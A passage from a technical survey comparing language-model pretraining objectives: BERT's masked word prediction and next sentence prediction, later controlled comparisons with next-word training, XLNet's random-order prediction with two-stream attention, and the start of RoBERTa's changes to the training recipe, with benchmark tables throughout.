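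| MNLI, matched | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| MRPC | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| STS-B | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

On sentence-pair tasks, ELMo did worse when fine-tuned than when its pretrained weights were frozen. The smaller BERT did equally well either way on MNLI and much better with fine-tuning on MRPC and STS-B. This is probably partly because an LSTM has more trouble than self-attention with relating words in two different sentences. Even the fine-tuned ELMo had an added attention layer between the sentences, and without it the STS-B dev score dropped from 80.2 to 38.5. Peters, Ruder and Smith gave more weight to the similarity between these tasks and BERT's pretraining, which included a task on pairs of text segments. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because BERT differs from ELMo in both architecture and pretraining.

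### Context from both sides

When BERT appeared in October 2018, ELMo still depended on a task-specific network, and ULMFiT had not been tested on tasks that compare two texts. GPT had neither limitation, but its vector for each token could depend only on the text up to that token. In an entailment task with the premise placed first, the vectors for the premise words could not depend on the hypothesis. This is a bigger problem for a task like SQuAD, which requires a decision about each word of a passage, because the words after a phrase often determine whether it is the answer.

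Context from the right clearly helped. ULMFiT's figures come from two classifiers, one built on a forward language model and one on a backward model, and averaging their predictions cut the IMDb test error from 5.30% to 4.58%. ULMFiT combined the two directions only in the final probabilities. ELMo combined them earlier, but still only after each model had processed the text separately, so when "river" came after "bank", both forward layers processed "bank" without information about "river".

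Replacing the LSTMs with Transformers did not remove this limit. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) describes an ELMo-style model with six Transformer layers for each direction. One stack masked the later tokens and the other masked the earlier ones, so the two stacks were as separate as ELMo's LSTMs.

Predicting the next word is useful for pretraining only if the network has no access to that word. If every token could draw on context from both sides, a network predicting "bank" from the first "the" in "She sat on the bank of the river" could copy the answer from the next position. A network with two-sided context in every layer therefore needed a different pretraining task.

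## BERT: pretraining by predicting hidden words

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. During pretraining it has to fill in words missing from a text, a task Devlin and colleagues call masked language modelling (MLM). They took the idea from the cloze test, a 1953 method of measuring how readable a passage is by asking people to restore its missing words.

BERT removes the words it has to predict from the input, because a two-sided network with more than one layer could otherwise copy the answer. Suppose such a network has to predict "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river", and its designers leave "bank" in the input but stop the predicting position from attending to it. This works in the first layer. But in that same layer "river" attends to "bank", so the vector for "river" now contains information about "bank". In the second layer the predicting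 position attends to "river" and recovers the answer. Each word would indirectly "see itself", as Devlin and colleagues put it, and the network could score well without learning much about language. Removing the word from the input prevents this because no position in any layer has access to it.

### The input

A BERT input is a single sequence of up to 512 tokens. It starts with a classification token, followed by a stretch of text called segment A, a separator token, segment B and another separator. Devlin and colleagues call the segments "sentences", although most are much longer than a sentence. In one of their examples, segment A is "the man went to the store" and segment B is "he bought a gallon of milk", which makes a sequence of 15 tokens including the three special ones.

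The first layer receives one vector for each token, the sum of its token, segment and position vectors. For the ninth token, "he", it receives the vector for the word "he" plus those for segment B and position 9.

The classification token has no meaning of its own. It comes first in the sequence, but its vector can gather information from the whole sequence because attention runs in both directions. BERT uses the token's final vector for tasks that need one label for the whole input. BERT learns vectors for its special tokens throughout pretraining, whereas GPT's start, delimiter and end markers were only introduced in fine-tuning.

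### The masking rule

Before each input reaches the network, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It then does one of three things to each chosen token:

- 80% of the time, it puts a special mask token in its place.
- 10% of the time, it puts in a random token from the vocabulary.
- 10% of the time, it leaves the token alone.

If the text is "my dog is hairy" and the program picks "hairy" as the word to predict, the network gets "my dog is" followed by the mask token eight times in ten. One time in ten it gets "my dog is apple", and one time in ten it gets the original sentence. In every case it has to predict "hairy".

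From a full input of 512 tokens, the program picks about 77 for the network to predict. It replaces about 61 with the mask token and 8 with random tokens, and leaves 8 unchanged. The input doesn't mark which of the visible tokens were picked.

The rule is complicated because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, so a network trained to predict only at mask tokens would have no direct training in handling ordinary words. Random replacements mean that a visible word may be wrong, so the network has to use context at every word. Unchanged tokens train it to use the visible word as well. The random tokens do little damage because they make up only 1.5% of the text.

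Devlin and colleagues tested several versions of the masking rule on the development sets of MNLI and of a task that requires finding names of people, places and organisations. For the names task, they also tried freezing BERT's weights and using its outputs as word vectors, as in ELMo.

| What chosen tokens become | MNLI, fine-tuned (accuracy) | Names, fine-tuned (F1) | Names, frozen (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
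| 80% mask, 10% random, 10% unchanged | 84.2 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| 100% mask | 84.3 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| 80% mask, 20% random | 84.1 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| 80% mask, 20% unchanged | 84.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| 100% random | 83.6 | 94.9 | 94.6 |

The exact mixture hardly matters with fine-tuning, probably because the network has time to adjust to inputs without mask tokens. When the network is frozen and cannot adjust, the mixture scores almost a point higher than using the mask token every time.

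### The loss

At each chosen position, BERT turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary of 30,000, using a softmax. If M is the set of chosen positions, xᵢ the original token at position i and x̃ the altered input, the loss is the average cross-entropy over the chosen positions:

L(MLM) = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

The other 435 or so positions in a full input contribute nothing to the loss. If the network gives the right tokens at three chosen positions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, and their average is 1.80. A network that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.3. On held-out text, the smaller BERT had a perplexity of 3.99, which corresponds to an average loss of about 1.4 and is roughly equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. The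 larger BERT had a perplexity of 3.23.

### Next sentence prediction

Filling in words does not directly train a network to relate two texts, which inference and question answering both require. Devlin and colleagues therefore added a second task, next sentence prediction (NSP), which also needs no human labels. Half the time, segment B is the text that really followed segment A. The other half, it is a random piece of the corpus. After "the man went to the store", the real continuation is about buying milk and the random one is about penguins. A small classifier on the final vector of the classification token has to decide which kind of pair it has, and the training loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses:

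L = L(MLM) + L(NSP)

The finished model got 97% to 98% of these decisions right. The score is probably high because the task is easy, since a random segment is usually about a different topic and a few words are enough to show it. Devlin and colleagues reported that NSP helped with inference and question answering, but RoBERTa's developers later disputed this.

### The text and the two sizes

The pretraining text consists of 800 million words from BooksCorpus, which GPT also trained on, and 2,500 million words from English Wikipedia, without its lists, tables and headings. Both sources contain whole documents with their sentences in order, which NSP and the long inputs require.

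Training took a million steps, each on a batch of 256 sequences. Devlin and colleagues put this at about 40 passes over the corpus, but that figure is right only if every sequence had 512 tokens. To save time, they used sequences of 128 tokens for the first 900,000 steps. If every batch held 256 sequences, the network processed about 43 billion tokens, a third of the number in 40 passes.

The smaller model, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 110 million weights. Its vocabulary of 30,000 vectors, each with 768 numbers, uses 23 million weights. Each layer has four 768 × 768 attention matrices and a feed-forward network that expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and then shrinks it back to 768. These use 7.1 million weights per layer, or 85 million in total. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each model took four days to train, BERT-base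 on 16 of Google's TPU chips and BERT-large on 64.

### A controlled test of two-sided context

BERT-base and GPT are the same size, but BERT's higher scores do not by themselves show that two-sided context is better. BERT had four times as much text and batches four times as large, and its developers chose a fine-tuning learning rate for each task, while GPT's used one rate for all tasks. To isolate the effect of context, Devlin and colleagues trained two more models of BERT-base's size on BERT's data with BERT's settings, both without NSP. One predicted masked words, and the other predicted the next word from left to right. They also tried adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right model during fine-tuning. All the scores are on dev sets.

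| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, plus two-way LSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The masked model scored higher on every task, by about half a point on SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI, 1.8 points on MNLI, nine on MRPC and 10.1 on SQuAD. If the answer to a SQuAD question is "articles 1 to 7", a left-to-right network must decide whether the answer starts at "articles" from a vector that contains nothing about "1 to 7". The gap on MRPC is harder to explain, because MRPC needs only one label for each pair of sentences.

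The LSTM supplies the missing right-hand context, and it recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points lost on SQuAD. It probably didn't recover the rest partly because its weights start from random values, so it has to learn to combine the two directions from SQuAD's labelled questions alone, and partly because it sits on top of 12 layers that have already processed every word without its right-hand context. In the masked model, words on both sides interact in every layer, and all those layers are pretrained. On the GLUE tasks the LSTM either made no difference or lowered the score, with the largest drop on MRPC, which has little training data.

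This experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, because the left-to-right model kept its one-sided attention in both. Devlin and colleagues had tried lifting the restriction for fine-tuning, but this lowered the scores. The comparison also used only one model size and a corpus that was small by later standards.

### Larger comparisons since 2025

Several groups have since repeated the comparison with newer Transformers and far more text. Many of them call next-word training *causal language modelling*. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, 2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens each. They fine-tuned all of them with two-sided attention, which removes one of the differences in BERT's experiment. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025)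 trained pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion weights, using the same text, the same layers and nearly the same recipe for both. Most of their models processed about 2 trillion tokens. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, 2026) did the same in English and Japanese with 10 to 20 billion tokens.

| Comparison | Weights | Pretraining text | MNLI, masked | MNLI, next word |
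|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | 110 million | 3.3 billion words, repeated | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | 610 million | 100 billion tokens | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| Weller and colleagues | 150 million | about 2 trillion tokens | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| Okada and colleagues | 500 million | about 10 billion tokens | 80.2 | 73.0 |

Scores can only be compared within a row because each group fine-tuned differently. For example, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after at most 1,000 batches of 32 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI. This is probably why their model scores below BERT-base despite having more than five times as many weights.

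Masked pretraining does better in every row, and its advantage on MNLI is larger than in BERT's own experiment. The MNLI advantage ranges from 1.9 to 3.6 points across the six sizes that Weller and colleagues tested. Their encoder with 150 million weights beat their decoder with 400 million, by 89.2 to 88.2. The decoders were usually ahead on tasks that involve generating text or choosing a continuation.

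The masked model of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also beat the next-word model on SQuAD, 77.8 to 69.4, even with two-sided attention in fine-tuning, so the gap does not come only from missing right-hand context at that stage. On finding names, however, next-word pretraining did about as well (an average F1 of 92.7 against 92.2), perhaps because the words just before a name are often enough to identify it.

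Okada and colleagues' experiment is the least controlled of the four, because their encoder and decoder differ in some layer details as well as in the training task. However, two other decoder designs also did worse than the encoder in their comparison of sentence vectors.

### Next-word training first, masked training second

Masked training uses its text inefficiently. In a 512-token input, BERT gets a training signal from about 77 tokens, while a next-word model gets one from practically every token. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw the effect early in training, even though they masked 40% of tokens. After 5,000 steps (about 12 billion tokens), next-word models scored 66.8 on MNLI and masked models 56.9. By 20,000 steps, masked models were ahead, at 79.4 to 73.9. Devlin and colleagues also found that masked training converged slightly more slowly, although their masked model overtook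 the left-to-right one on MNLI almost immediately.

This suggested starting with one task and finishing with the other. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept the total at 42,000 steps and varied the split.

| Next-word steps, then masked steps | MNLI | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 42,000 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| 10,000, then 32,000 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| 21,000, then 21,000 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| 32,000, then 10,000 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
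| 42,000, then 0 | 75.5 | 69.4 |

Models did best when next-word prediction made up about the first quarter of training, and a model that never trained on masked words did far worse. The gain over masked training alone was 1.2 points on MNLI, which is smaller than the 1.8-point range among purely masked models of the same size, which scored from 81.3 to 83.1 depending on the share of tokens masked. The same split also did best by about a point in runs of 12,000 and 22,000 steps, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

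Weller and colleagues got a different result when they trained already pretrained decoders for another 50 billion tokens on predicting masked words with two-sided attention. On MNLI, the decoder with 150 million weights improved only from 85.6 to 85.8, against 89.2 for the matching encoder, and the one with 400 million weights got slightly worse. The extra training helped with finding relevant passages, but the converted decoders with 150 million or more weights still scored slightly below the encoders on that task.

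Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran almost the same experiment, giving an already trained next-word model about 52 billion tokens of masked training. Its MNLI accuracy rose from 75.5 to 84.0, compared with 83.3 for a masked model given the same extra training. On SQuAD, the next-word model reached 78.1, below the masked model's 79.0.

The two groups therefore agree that masked training from scratch beats next-word training from scratch on these tasks. They disagree on whether a next-word model can catch up with extra masked training. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale. They argue that models learn faster from limited text with next-word training, so starting with it helps at 100 billion tokens but not at 2 trillion. The studies also differed in the length of the extra masked training, which was half as long as the original pretraining in one and about a fortieth as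 long in the other.

Some evidence counts against the first part of this explanation. If the head start faded with more text, the mixed schedule should have gained less in longer runs, but its lead on MNLI was 1.2 points at 12,000 steps, 1.0 at 22,000 and 1.2 at 42,000. But even the longest run used only a twentieth of the text in *Seq vs Seq*. The methods also differed, since Weller and colleagues masked 15% of tokens rather than 40% and predicted each hidden token from the vector of the token before it, to stay closer to what a decoder had learned. Neither group varied the length of the first phase in its conversion experiment, so the cause remains unclear.

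Two papers from 2026 support a role for both next-word and masked training. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) started from small next-word models released by Google and Alibaba. Allowing two-sided attention only in fine-tuning lowered their scores on XNLI, a multilingual version of the inference task, much as it had for BERT's left-to-right model. After 10 billion tokens of masked training, the scores were 0.8 and 2.7 points above those of the unmodified models. The comparison included no encoder trained from scratch on the same text, so it shows that masked training helps a decoder but not that the decoder then matches such an encoder.

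Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, instead started from pretrained encoders. They adapted the encoders to medical text by training them to predict the next word, then returning to masked training for a tenth as long. This raised the average F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points on French medical tasks and by 0.3 to 0.8 on English ones, compared with masked training alone on the same data. The gain seems to depend on changes in the lowest layers. When they froze the first eight of 22 layers during the next-word phase, the French score fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the 58.9 from masked training alone. Freezing the middle layers lowered it only to 61.2. They suggest that the English gains were smaller because the English encoder had already trained on some medical text.

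The amount of training text can matter more than the choice of pretraining task. Okada and colleagues also fine-tuned a decoder that was the same size as their own models but had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many. Even with left-to-right attention, it scored 84.9 on MNLI and 87.5 on SQuAD, against 80.2 and 85.5 for the encoder they had trained from scratch. However, the encoder scored higher on the Japanese version of SQuAD, 74.6 to 73.0.

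## XLNet: predicting words in random orders

BERT can use context from both sides only because its training program hides the words it has to predict. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), of Carnegie Mellon University and Google, argued in *XLNet* that hiding words harms pretraining in two ways. Their model predicts words one at a time, as GPT does, but in a random order instead of left to right.

### Two faults in masked training

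BERT predicts each hidden word separately, from the visible text alone. In Yang and colleagues' example, the text is "New York is a city" and both "New" and "York" are hidden. BERT's training maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

A model that predicts "New" first, and then uses it, maximises

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

Suppose the training text contained only "New York is a city" and "Los Angeles is a city", equally often. With both words of the name hidden, BERT's best prediction is a probability of 0.5 each for "New" and "Los", and 0.5 each for "York" and "Angeles". Its loss on "New York" is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, and it treats "New Angeles" as being as likely as "New York". XLNet's loss is 0.69, because "York" is certain once "New" is known.

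BERT can still learn that "York" follows "New" from the many inputs in which "New" stays visible. Song, Tan and colleagues (2020) calculated in *MPNet* that when BERT and XLNet each predict 15% of the tokens, BERT predicts each one from 85% of the text and XLNet from 92.5% on average. In a full input of 512 tokens, this gives XLNet about 38 more tokens of context.

The other fault is that the mask token appears in pretraining but never in real text. BERT's masking rule, which leaves some of the chosen words unchanged, was meant to reduce this mismatch. Yang and colleagues argued that leaving words unchanged does not solve the problem, because the rule can do so only rarely. Otherwise the network could copy the answer.

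The mismatch had little effect on results. *ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a later encoder, tested replacing the mask tokens with words proposed by a small second network. The average GLUE dev score rose only from 82.2 to 82.4. Devlin and colleagues had also found that varying the masking rule barely changed the results after fine-tuning.

### The permutation objective

The probability of a text is a product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, and this holds for any order of prediction. A text of T tokens has T! possible orders, or 120 for the five words of the example. XLNet's training program draws an order z at random for each text and maximises

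E_z [ Σ_t log p(x_{z_t} | x_{z_<t}) ]

Here z_t is the t-th position in the order, x_{z_t} is the token at that position, and x_{z_<t} are the tokens that come earlier in the order. E_z is the average over random orders. A left-to-right model such as GPT is the special case in which the order is always 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", the network predicts "York" from the four other words. With the order "York", "city", "New", "is", "a", it predicts "New" from "York" and "city". Over many orders, every word serves as context for every other, so the network learns to use the words on both sides of the one it predicts.

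XLNet randomizes the order of prediction but keeps the text in its normal order. "New" has position 1 no matter when it is predicted, and the attention mask enforces the random order by blocking the tokens that come later in that order. Keeping the text in its normal order matters because fine-tuning uses only normally ordered text.

### Why XLNet needs two streams

An ordinary decoder cannot train this way. It predicts the next token from the vector of the last token it processed. This works from left to right because the target is always the following position. In a random order, the target after "is", "a" and "city" could be position 1 or position 2. The decoder's vector is the same in both cases, so it gives both positions the same probabilities, although the correct words are "New" and "York".

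BERT avoids this problem because the mask token at position 1 carries a vector for that position. XLNet has no mask token, and a single vector at position 1 cannot work for both predictions, because it must not contain the word "New" when XLNet predicts that word but must contain it when XLNet predicts "York" next.

Yang and colleagues therefore keep two vectors for a position. The *content* vector h contains information about the word and its context, like an ordinary Transformer vector. The *query* vector g contains information about the position and the context, but not the word. Layer m updates them as follows, where i is the position z_t:

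- **Query stream:** gᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ ← Attention(Q = gᵢ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, KV = h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ at the positions before i in the order)
- **Content stream:** hᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ ← Attention(Q = hᵢ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, KV = h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ at the positions before i in the order and at i itself)

Q stands for the queries, and KV for the vectors that supply the keys and values. The two rules differ only in whether position i itself is among the keys and values. For the order "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", the two streams draw on these words:

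| Position of | Content stream | Query stream |
|---|---|---|
| is | is | not needed |
| a | is, a | not needed |
| city | is, a, city | not needed |
| New | is, a, city, New | is, a, city |
| York | is, a, city, New, York | is, a, city, New |

The content stream starts from the ordinary token vectors. Every query vector starts as the same learned vector, and the attention scores introduce the differences between positions. The model predicts the word by applying a softmax layer to the final query vector. Both streams use the same weights, so the query stream adds computation but almost no parameters. Fine-tuning drops the query stream and uses the content stream as a normal Transformer.

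### Predicting only the end of the order

In early trials, training on whole random orders converged slowly. The first words in an order have almost no context, so predicting them teaches the network little. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*. They trained two decoders with the same architecture on the same text, and the one that predicted words in random orders learned much more slowly at first than the left-to-right one.

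XLNet therefore uses *partial prediction*, predicting only the last tokens in each order, about one in K, and using the rest as context. With K = 6, that is about 85 tokens in a 512-token input, close to BERT's 77. XLNet also picks its targets in runs of one to five neighbouring tokens. Neighbours such as "New" and "York" are then hidden together more often than under BERT's rule, and predicting tokens separately does the most harm in such cases.

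XLNet predicts only some of the words in each text, which makes it similar to masked training. Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), including XLNet co-developer Zihang Dai, describe it in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* as masked language modelling with random attention masks. Liao, Jiang and Liu (2020) proved in *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* that predicting all the words in random orders is equivalent to masked training in which the share of hidden tokens is chosen at random for each text, uniformly between 0 and 100%.

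The proof compares how often each context occurs. In a random order, the number of words before a target is equally likely to be anything from zero to all the others, and every set of that size is equally likely. With a random masking rate r, the chance of hiding one particular set of K out of N tokens is

∫₀¹ rᴷ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ᴷ dr = K!(N − K)! / (N + 1)!

Here K is the number of hidden tokens, not XLNet's setting of the same name. There are N!/(K!(N − K)!) sets of that size, so every K from 0 to N has the same probability, 1/(N + 1), and the network is trained on the same predictions from the same contexts. By the same reasoning, if we ignore the runs of neighbours, XLNet's partial version corresponds to a masking rate that varies between zero and about one sixth. The two methods still compute their predictions differently. XLNet covers many contexts in one pass, but its visible words attend only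 to words earlier in the order, whereas BERT's attend to one another in both directions.

### Memory and relative positions

XLNet takes its name and two parts of its design from a left-to-right language model that Dai et al. (2019) introduced in *Transformer-XL*. An ordinary Transformer cuts a long text into segments and processes each on its own. Transformer-XL stores the vectors that every layer computed for the previous segment, and the current segment can attend to them as extra keys and values. The gradient stops at the stored vectors, as the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) explains, so training does not have to work back through earlier segments. With the stored vectors written as h̃, the content stream becomes

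hᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ ← Attention(Q = hᵢ⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, KV = [h̃⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, h⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ at the positions up to i in the order])

The memory works whatever order the previous segment had, because position information depends only on where words stand in the text.

The second part is relative position. Instead of adding a position vector to each token, as BERT does, Transformer-XL puts the distance between two tokens into the attention score. *Memory-efficient Stochastic methods for Memory-based Transformers* (2023) breaks the score of token i with token j into four terms, which in simplified notation are

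score = qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · r₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎ + u · kⱼ + v · r₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎

The first term is the ordinary match between query and key. The vector r represents the distance, so the second term depends on what token i is and how far away j is. The vectors u and v are the same for all tokens, so they let a head favour certain words or distances whatever token i is, for example the word immediately before it. XLNet treats BERT's two segments similarly, marking only whether two tokens belong to the same one.

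### The comparison on the same text

The final XLNet trained on about 33 billion tokens, more than eight times the size of BERT's corpus, so comparing their scores does not show the effect of the method alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a large version on only BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, using BERT's pretraining settings. On each task, they compared it with the best-scoring of three versions of BERT-large: the original, one that hides whole words instead of fragments, and one trained without next sentence prediction (NSP).

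| Task | Best of three BERTs | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| QNLI | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| RTE | 74.0 | 81.2 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| CoLA | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| STS-B | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| RACE | 75.1 | 77.4 |

SQuAD 1.1 is the original version, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, and its passages average more than 300 words.

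XLNet scores higher than BERT on every task, even though each BERT score is the best of three variants. The average gain over the eight GLUE tasks is 1.7 points, but more than half of the total gain comes from RTE, a dataset so small that scores vary considerably with the random seed. Without RTE, the average gain is 0.9 points.

More text and longer training improved XLNet more than its new method did. On MNLI, XLNet gained 1.1 points over BERT when trained on the same text. It gained another 2.4 points, reaching 90.8, when trained on its full corpus with the settings of RoBERTa, a masked model released soon after XLNet. *ELECTRA* estimates that pretraining XLNet took about 20 times as much computation as pretraining BERT-large.

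### Separating the architecture from the objective

The same-text comparison still changes several things at once, so Yang and colleagues trained a series of smaller models, each the size of BERT-base, on BooksCorpus and Wikipedia. The most important one keeps BERT's masked training but uses the Transformer-XL architecture. Each result is the median of five runs.

| Model | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI, matched | SST-2 |
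|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.3 | 76.30 | 84.34 | 92.78 |
| Masked training on Transformer-XL | 65.03 | 79.56 | 84.88 | 92.60 |
| XLNet, K = 7 | 66.05 | 81.33 | 85.84 | 92.66 |
| XLNet, K = 6 | 66.66 | 80.98 | 85.63 | 93.35 |
| XLNet without memory | 65.55 | 80.15 | 85.32 | 92.78 |
| XLNet without runs of neighbouring targets | 65.95 | 80.61 | 85.49 | 93.12 |
| XLNet with NSP | 66.76 | 79.83 | 85.32 | 92.89 |

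On SQuAD 2.0, XLNet with K = 7 beats BERT by 5.0 points. The change in architecture alone accounts for 3.3 of those points, about two thirds. It accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5 points gained on MNLI, about a third, and 0.7 of the 1.75 gained on RACE. On SST-2, neither the architecture nor the training objective gives a clear gain.

The remainder is not all due to random orders, because XLNet also predicts runs of consecutive tokens and the masked model does not. The fairer comparison, between the masked Transformer-XL and XLNet without runs, puts the gain from random orders at about 1.0 point on SQuAD 2.0, 0.9 on RACE and 0.6 on MNLI. For scale, changing K from 7 to 6 shifted the SQuAD score by 0.35 and the RACE score by 0.6.

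Relative positions probably account for most of the gain from the Transformer-XL architecture. Liao and colleagues trained two masked models that differed only in how they represented positions. Moving from absolute to relative positions raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.3 to 81.5 and MNLI from 84.5 to 85.0. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same gains from the whole Transformer-XL architecture. The masked model with relative positions matched XLNet's published scores for the same size and text, scoring 81.5 against 81.3 on SQuAD 2.0 and 86.0 against 85.8 on MNLI. It had neither two-stream attention nor a memory, although its training settings differed from XLNet's in other ways.

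### Later tests of random orders

Two other groups each trained masked and random-order models in a single codebase. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), at Facebook, did so in *BART*, leaving out XLNet's relative positions and memory so that only the training task differed. Song and colleagues compared the two tasks in their work on MPNet.

| Comparison | SQuAD version | F1, masked | F1, random order | MNLI, masked | MNLI, random order |
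|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, without runs | 2.0 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Lewis and colleagues | 1.1 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.5 | 83.7 |
| Song and colleagues | 1.1 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Song and colleagues | 2.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

The advantage on MNLI shrinks to 0.2 points in one test and disappears in the other. On SQuAD it ranges from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.2. Lewis and colleagues' random-order model did worse than XLNet itself, which they attribute partly to its lack of relative positions and memory.

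Song and colleagues found a fault in XLNet's training that may explain part of this. Suppose the text is "the task is sentence classification" and the last two words are hidden. BERT receives two mask tokens, which show that exactly two tokens are missing. XLNet predicts "sentence" without information about how many words follow, so the text could equally continue with "pair classification". Fine-tuning always supplies the whole text, so this is another mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. MPNet also predicts in random orders, but it restores the mask tokens that XLNet removed, placing them at the positions not yet predicted. In the same set of experiments, adding them raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 81.0 to 83.3 and MNLI from 85.6 to 86.2.

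### Why later encoders kept masked words

The gain from random orders was small, and RoBERTa came close to XLNet with masked training alone. XLNet's method was also harder to implement, and Liao and colleagues call its two-stream attention "a bit complex and memory consuming". MPNet is the main exception among the encoders here. At the smaller size, it averaged 87.9 on the GLUE dev sets and RoBERTa averaged 86.4, although MPNet also added relative positions and hid whole words.

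The encoder described in *ELECTRA* soon came close to XLNet's accuracy with less than a fifth of the computation, scoring 90.5 on the MNLI dev set against XLNet's 90.8. It learns to detect which words in a text a small second network has replaced, so it gets a training signal from every token. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) concludes that XLNet took a lot of computation to train and that models that improve masked training directly have largely replaced it.

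Researchers have since returned to two-stream attention for generating text. *Masked diffusion* models start from a sequence of mask tokens and fill it in over several steps, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting words in random orders. Most of these models are encoders and must recompute attention over the whole text at each step. A decoder can store and reuse its earlier results, and several recent designs use XLNet's two streams to build one, including the design in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026).

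Pynadath and Zhang (2026) suggest in *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* that the second stream does more than hide the word being predicted. With a single stream, one vector has to both predict the next word and summarise everything so far. The prediction depends mostly on nearby words in the text, while the summary depends mostly on the latest word in the order. These are usually the same word when reading from left to right, but not in a random order. They built a single-stream decoder that receives the target's position without its content. It matched a masked diffusion model on sequences of 128 characters and fell clearly behind at 1,024, as their explanation predicts. The models had only 8 million weights, and the experiment did not include a two-stream model, so it does not test directly whether a second stream would close the gap.

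## RoBERTa and the training recipe: data, length, batch size and masking

XLNet differed from BERT in its training task, architecture, training text and amount of training, so its lead had several possible causes. A few weeks after XLNet appeared, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, tested how much the amount of training and other routine settings mattered. The group, from Facebook and the University of Washington, kept BERT's network and masked training, changed the rest of the recipe, and concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained".

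The original BERT experiments had already given some evidence that longer pretraining helps. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-base gained almost a full point on MNLI between step 500,000 and step 1,000,000, when training stopped.

| Setting | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | chosen in advance | chosen afresh each time |
| Next sentence prediction (NSP) | yes | no |
| Input length | 128 tokens for 90% of steps, then 512 | up to 512 throughout |
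| Sequences per batch | 256 | 8,192 |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens, built from bytes |
| Text | books and Wikipedia, 16 GB | 160 GB from five sources |
| Steps | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Liu and colleagues tested several of these changes separately on networks the size of BERT-base, trained on BooksCorpus and Wikipedia. They report median development-set scores over five runs.

### Fresh masks and full-length inputs

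Before training BERT, Devlin and colleagues made ten copies of the text, each with different words hidden. The network processed each copy four times over 40 passes. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues instead chose new words to hide every time a sequence entered the network.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Liu and colleagues' version, stored masks | 78.3 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
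| Liu and colleagues' version, fresh masks | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 |

Fresh masks raised the SQuAD score by 0.4 points and lowered the MNLI score by 0.3, so they made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues kept them because they are more efficient and because stored masks repeat more often in longer training runs.

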